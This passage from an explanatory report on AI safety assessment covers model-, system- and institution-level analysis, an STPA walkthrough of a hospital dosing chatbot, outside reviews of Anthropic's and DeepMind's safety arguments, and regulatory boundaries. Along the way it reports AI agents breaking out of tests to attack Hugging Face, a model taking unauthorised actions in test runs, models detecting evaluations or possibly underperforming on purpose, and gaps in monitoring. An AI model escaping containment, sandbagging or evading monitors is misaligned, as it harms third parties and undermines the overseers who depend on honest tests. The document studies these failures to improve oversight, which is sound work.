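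| OpenAI, September | A stored copy of the web only | Through a gap in the restrictions, which the agent found |
| OpenAI, July | A service for installing software | Through unknown flaws, which the agents found and used |

The claim fits the UK case easily, because people had connected the model to the internet. It fits Anthropic's incidents fairly well, because people had set up the connection, though unknowingly. It fits the July case badly, because nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents to Hugging Face and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. The agents created the connection themselves, and whether they could do so depended on their abilities.

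A defender could reply that OpenAI had already embedded the agents by placing them in a company network with a flawed service. The claim would then fit every case here, but only on the isolation reading, that a model needs some causal path to the outside world to affect it. It would also no longer support the usual practical conclusion, that we can wait for deployment, because a training run on a company network would count as an institutional system. Embedding would then begin before the model is finished, and waiting for deployment would miss the period in which OpenAI's agents did their damage.

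The evidence supports a more modest claim, that the consequences of running a model depend heavily on its setting at every stage, including training and testing. OpenAI's hundredfold difference between two set-ups is one piece of that evidence. Another is the comparison from July between the roughly 1,200 agents that found the message board and the tens of thousands of others that OpenAI launched. The attack grew out of that board, where agents shared discoveries and persuaded one another to continue, and few of them could have got as far alone.

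## What safety analysts and regulators examine

The model and its setting both affect how much harm occurs, so safety analysts can work at three levels. At the *model level*, they test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. At the *system level*, they examine the tools, permissions and monitoring around it. At the *institution level*, they examine the staff, incentives and procedures of the organisation that runs it.

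| Level | A typical question | Main evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can it exploit a software flaw, and does it try to? | Capability and behaviour tests | What its outputs lead to in a particular place |
| AI system | What can it reach, and would anyone notice? | Permissions, logs, attempts to break out | Activity that nobody logs, and alerts that nobody acts on |
| Institution | Who can stop a run, and do they have reason to? | Interviews, procedures, incident records | What the next model will be able to do |

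Developers can easily repeat tests on each new model, but a good score may mean little. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic cautions that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it did better on tests somebody built. A model that refused every question about self-harm would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis. Models may also detect that they are being tested. For this reason, METR doubted in March 2026 that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough. The problem seems to be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

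System-level work can find behaviour that no test was designed to detect. After its first search for break-ins missed a case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The method depends on complete records and on a model that judges other models fairly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and that models assigned to assess other models have misbehaved.

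Only analysis at the level of the institution can explain why people ignored a warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the break-in at Hugging Face. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that the industry has to look beyond specific rules to its culture. Mowshowitz, who quotes Robinson in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks people who want to get around a rule will always find a way. But culture is hard to measure, and a careful company can still be wrong about what its model can do.

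METR has begun to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. In June, METR concluded that periodically assessing a whole company was more promising than assessing each model at its public release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so an assessment at release would have missed it.

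### A hospital chatbot, step by step

Engineers have several ways to trace how a system could cause harm. McDermid and colleagues describe two older ones. In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start from a hazard and work down to the failures that could combine to cause it. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they start from the failure of one part and work up to its effect on the whole system. Engineers use both methods to find things that break, whereas they use Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find unsafe actions, including those that occur while every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

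Suppose nurses on a children's ward ask a chatbot for drug doses. The chatbot looks up the hospital's guidelines and answers, and the nurse gives the dose. For one drug, the guideline is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every six hours, so an 18 kg child should get 270 mg each time, or 1,080 mg a day. The hospital and drug are invented, but the steps follow the method.

The first step is to identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a child's death or injury from too much of the drug, and the matching hazard is that a child is about to get too much. The other loss is death or injury from an untreated illness, and the matching hazard is that a child is getting too little of the drug or getting it too late. Both hazards matter because a chatbot that refused to discuss doses would remove only the first.

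**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst draws up who controls what, and what information each controller gets back:

| Controller | What it controls | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Staffing, and rules for using the chatbot | Incident reports |
| Pharmacy | The guidelines that the chatbot searches | Incident reports, questions from wards |
| Chatbot | The advice that the nurse sees | The drug and weight that the nurse typed |
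| Nurse | The dose that the child gets | The child's condition |

The chatbot receives no information about what happened to the child, so it can't detect that its advice was wrong. The pharmacy learns of a mistake only if somebody reports it.

**Step 3: unsafe actions.** For each action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the chatbot's advice on a dose, they are:

- *It does not give the advice.* A nurse needs a dose urgently, and the chatbot declines to answer.
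- *It gives advice that creates a hazard.* The dose is too high for the child's weight.
- *It gives the advice at the wrong time.* It answers before a blood test shows that the child's kidneys are failing.
- *It stops too soon or goes on too long.* The answer reaches its length limit just before the words "no more than four doses a day".

The analyst repeats this for the nurse, the pharmacy and the management. An unsafe action by the pharmacy, for example, is changing a guideline without removing the old version.

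**Step 4: causal scenarios.** The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe action could still lead to a hazard:

- *Misreading.* The chatbot correctly answers "1,080 mg a day in four doses". A hurried nurse gives 1,080 mg at once, four times the right dose.
- *Numerical flip.* The search returns two guidelines, a current one that says "every six hours" and an old one that says "every four". The model scores "six" and "four" almost equally, and other requests in the batch change the rounding enough to put "four" ahead. The child gets six doses a day, or 1,620 mg.
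- *Silent hardware fault.* A defective chip corrupts a number inside the model. The chatbot writes 720 mg where it should have written 270, in a fluent sentence and without any error signal.
- *Outdated guideline.* The pharmacy lowers the recommended dose of a drug, but nobody updates the file that the chatbot searches. It gives every nurse the old dose.
- *Missing check.* The ward is short of staff, so nurses stop having a colleague check each dose. This produces no wrong doses by itself, but it lets the others through.

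In the first scenario, neither the model nor the chip makes a mistake, so tests of either one would find nothing.

### How the scenarios compare

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so the hospital has to get those elsewhere. Suppose its nurses ask 100,000 questions a year:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Wrong answers or readings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical flip | Rounding changes whether 0.14% of answers are right, half of them for the worse | 70, offset by about 70 corrected answers |
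| Silent hardware fault | The model runs on eight GPUs, with a 0.8% chance that one is faulty; a faulty one spoils 1 answer in 10,000 | 0.08 |
| Misreading | Nurses misread 1 answer in 1,000 | 100 |
| Outdated guideline | 1 question in 200 is about the changed drug | 500 |

Kadadekar measured the 0.14% on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, using small models and automatic scoring. The 0.8% follows from Meta's estimate of one faulty device in a thousand. The other rates are invented, and different ones would change the ranking. A hospital would have to observe its staff to measure its own rate of misreading.

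Some differences between the scenarios don't depend on the exact rates. A flip at a near-tie is about as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong, because neither batch's rounding is more likely to be right. Rounding therefore hardly changes the total number of wrong doses and mostly changes which patients get them, whereas misreading adds wrong doses without offsetting corrections.

Hardware faults are rare on average but concentrated in a few hospitals. If the faulty chip spoiled every answer instead of one in 10,000, the average would rise to 800 wrong answers per hospital a year. But more than 99% of hospitals would have none, and the rest would get only wrong answers until someone noticed, probably on the first day. A chip that fails occasionally is more dangerous because it can harm a few children without anyone noticing the fault.

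The scenarios also need different remedies. Batch-invariant software would stop the answer from flipping between "six" and "four", but every nurse would then get the same answer, which might be the wrong one. Deleting the old guideline would remove the near-tie. A small separate program that multiplies the weight by 15 would catch the hardware fault but not the misreading, because in that case the chatbot's answer was correct. To prevent the misreading, the hospital could change the display to show only the next dose ("Give 270 mg now").

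A medicine cabinet that released at most one dose for the child's recorded weight would stop both the 720 mg and the 1,080 mg, whatever had caused them. But if the ward's scale were set to pounds and showed 40 for the same child, the chatbot, the checking program and the cabinet would all accept 600 mg, because all three use that weight. McDermid and colleagues call this a *common cause failure*, in which one underlying problem defeats several protections.

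Hospitals have made such mistakes with earlier machines. Kroll and colleagues recall the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Confidence in its design led operators and regulators to discount the incidents. In the ward's control structure, that failure would belong in the column for what each controller learns in return.

An STPA is only as complete as the structure its analysts draw. If they had left out the pharmacy, they would probably have missed the outdated guideline. STPA also cannot measure how often the model on its own gives a wrong dose, so analysts have to test the model for that.

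### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

AI developers now publish arguments that their models are safe enough, and outsiders have begun to review those arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely and that existing safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The argument therefore relies on evidence about both the models and the systems around them. For some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic also considers catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use, which suggests that risk can arise before a model is released.

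In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

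It matters which part of the argument carries the weight. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model (a 10% chance), enough capability to cause one (1%) and a failure of the safeguards (10%). If these are independent, the combined chance is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. If the next model certainly has the capability, the chance rises to one in 100, although neither its alignment nor the safeguards have got worse. The numbers are invented, but any argument that rests mainly on limited capability weakens in this way as models improve.

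There is some evidence that this has started. In November, with much more access to non-public data, METR reviewed the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This doesn't refute the first of the eight claims, because skill at research is a different ability from acting covertly. It does suggest that a developer can pass one of its own warning points without being sure it has.

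For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons to discount a favourable verdict from METR. There is less reason to discount its criticisms, since a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's evidence far from adequate.

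### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind had argued more narrowly that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own position, to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough ability to meet this requirement.

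Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the safety case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found no adequate description of what it covered. "The model" could have meant the language model alone or together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", without specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. If the term covered all of Google, it would include about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The scope matters because a model that helps a few researchers summarise papers poses a very different risk from one that edits a browser's code.

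To fill such gaps, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers a model of the system and a model of its surroundings. They mention the kind of control structure used in STPA as one option for the second model. In the hospital example, the control structure showed the pharmacy's part in the risk.

They also looked for cases of severe harm that needed no stealth. One was the faulty security update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was at Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty code on August 1, 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people under ordinary supervision made one change that got through. A misaligned model might likewise need to get only one harmful change past review,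 without having to stay hidden for months.

The first case is stronger than the second. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate scheming. Still, a single counterexample is enough to refute DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

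DeepMind needed to show that its model lacked the relevant abilities in real use, but Barrett and colleagues judged the test results only weak evidence of this. They considered the results moderately good evidence that the model would fail the particular tasks in the tests. The model could have underperformed on purpose, or might have done better with different tools. Barrett and colleagues also criticised DeepMind for assessing only the product. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also examine how an organisation develops and supervises what it makes. DeepMind did not specify what would make its conclusion out of date, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked, because those abilities make products more useful.

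Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had ever used the case to decide on a deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of the gaps are easier to excuse if it was exploratory research, but anyone who copied its structure for a real decision would have the same gaps.

Both reviews concern arguments from inability. In each, the reviewers found that evidence about the model supported a weaker conclusion than the developer wanted. METR still accepted the developer's conclusion for the time being. Barrett and colleagues considered the case too incomplete to judge how much confidence it deserved.

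### Starting from the harm

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the most general case for institution-level assessment. It argues that harm comes from interactions between people, organisations and technology, so analysts should assess all of them together. It recommends that analysts start with the harm they want to prevent, as STPA does, and then look for everything that contributes to it. In many current safety efforts, analysts instead start with something a model can do and then imagine how it might cause harm.

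One of the essay's examples is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. In response to the levee failures, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees don't fix those. Similarly, a company could remove one dangerous ability after another from its models without much reducing the harm people suffer.

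Car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable misuse, even where the law or a contract forbids it. The essay suggests treating chatbots similarly. Users hold very long conversations in which a model's safety training becomes less effective, and a rule against this in the terms of service won't stop them.

The essay has four recommendations for policymakers:

1. Map the technical and organisational parts of the system that contribute to a particular harm.
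2. Have the organisations that use AI assess the risks of each specific use, and not broad risks to society.
3. Rely less on developers and users of AI to assess themselves, and bring in outsiders with relevant expertise.
4. Pay for the research and shared facilities that such assessments need.

The third recommendation fits the evidence from both reviews, in which outsiders found problems that the developers had left unresolved. It would also help buyers such as small clinics, which have neither the staff nor the access to assess a dosage chatbot alone.

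The second recommendation is harder to apply to the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face could hardly have assessed the risks of an OpenAI test it didn't know about. An analyst could still map the test as a system of people and machines, with OpenAI as both developer and user, but only OpenAI could have supplied the facts, including what its agents could do.

Supporters of model-level rules reply that a change made during training or before release reaches every later use, while a hospital's safeguards protect only that hospital. The essay accepts that such changes can help, for instance by removing a model's ability to produce images of child abuse, but objects to relying on them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose criticism of model-centred rules the essay endorses, have since extended the institutional approach to developers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*,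 they propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves and argue that controlling agents should become a job of its own, as cybersecurity did.

### Where the rules put the boundary

Laws and company policies have to specify the moment at which duties begin, and they choose different moments:

| Rule or proposal | The line it draws | What applies before public release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market, or putting a system into service | An exemption for research and testing, with exceptions |
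| California's SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party | Separate duties on large developers for internal use |
| OpenAI's policy | Each move to wider use | A review before staff use, and another before release |
| Amodei's proposals | Training a risky model, or using a much stronger one to build the next | Government power to block training, and a waiting period |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company *places a model on the market* when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. It *puts a system into service* when it supplies the system for first use, including use by the company itself for the intended purpose, so a system can come under the Act without an outside customer. The Act exempts research, testing and development before either step, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that a developer makes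 and uses solely for scientific research.

The drafters of these terms do not seem to have had escaped tests in mind. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption places the summer's tests outside the law. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That definition describes a planned trial, so it may not cover a test that OpenAI had planned to keep sealed, even though the test led to an attack on a real company's servers.

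A second reply is stronger but narrower. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, and about 5% of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The rest ran on the unreleased research model. On a strict reading, the same attack could fall under the Act for some agents and outside it for others, depending on which model they ran on. The European Commission may soon rule on the dispute. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

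California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but doesn't count giving it to outsiders mainly for testing. Some of its rules also apply before deployment. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks. This avoids having to argue that internal use is a kind of deployment.

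The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The law also gives developers much discretion in how they meet its duties on internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework, saying the company needs flexibility.

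OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic's risk report also describes a review before internal deployment. A review before internal use would catch a problem earlier than a check at release, but a model can do damage while it is still in research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A test meant to inform a review can itself cause harm, so it needs its own safeguards.

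Amodei would have regulation begin even earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, along with government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Under these rules, the government could intervene before a model exists, and a company's use of its own model would be regulated even if no one outside the company used it.

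The plan would also require companies to have evaluators inside them, which is now voluntary. Anthropic committed to this in September and chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A law could set terms for the evaluators' independence, which a voluntary arrangement leaves to the company.

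David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford assessments more easily than small ones, and a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic earlier in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. The objection is weakest against the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.
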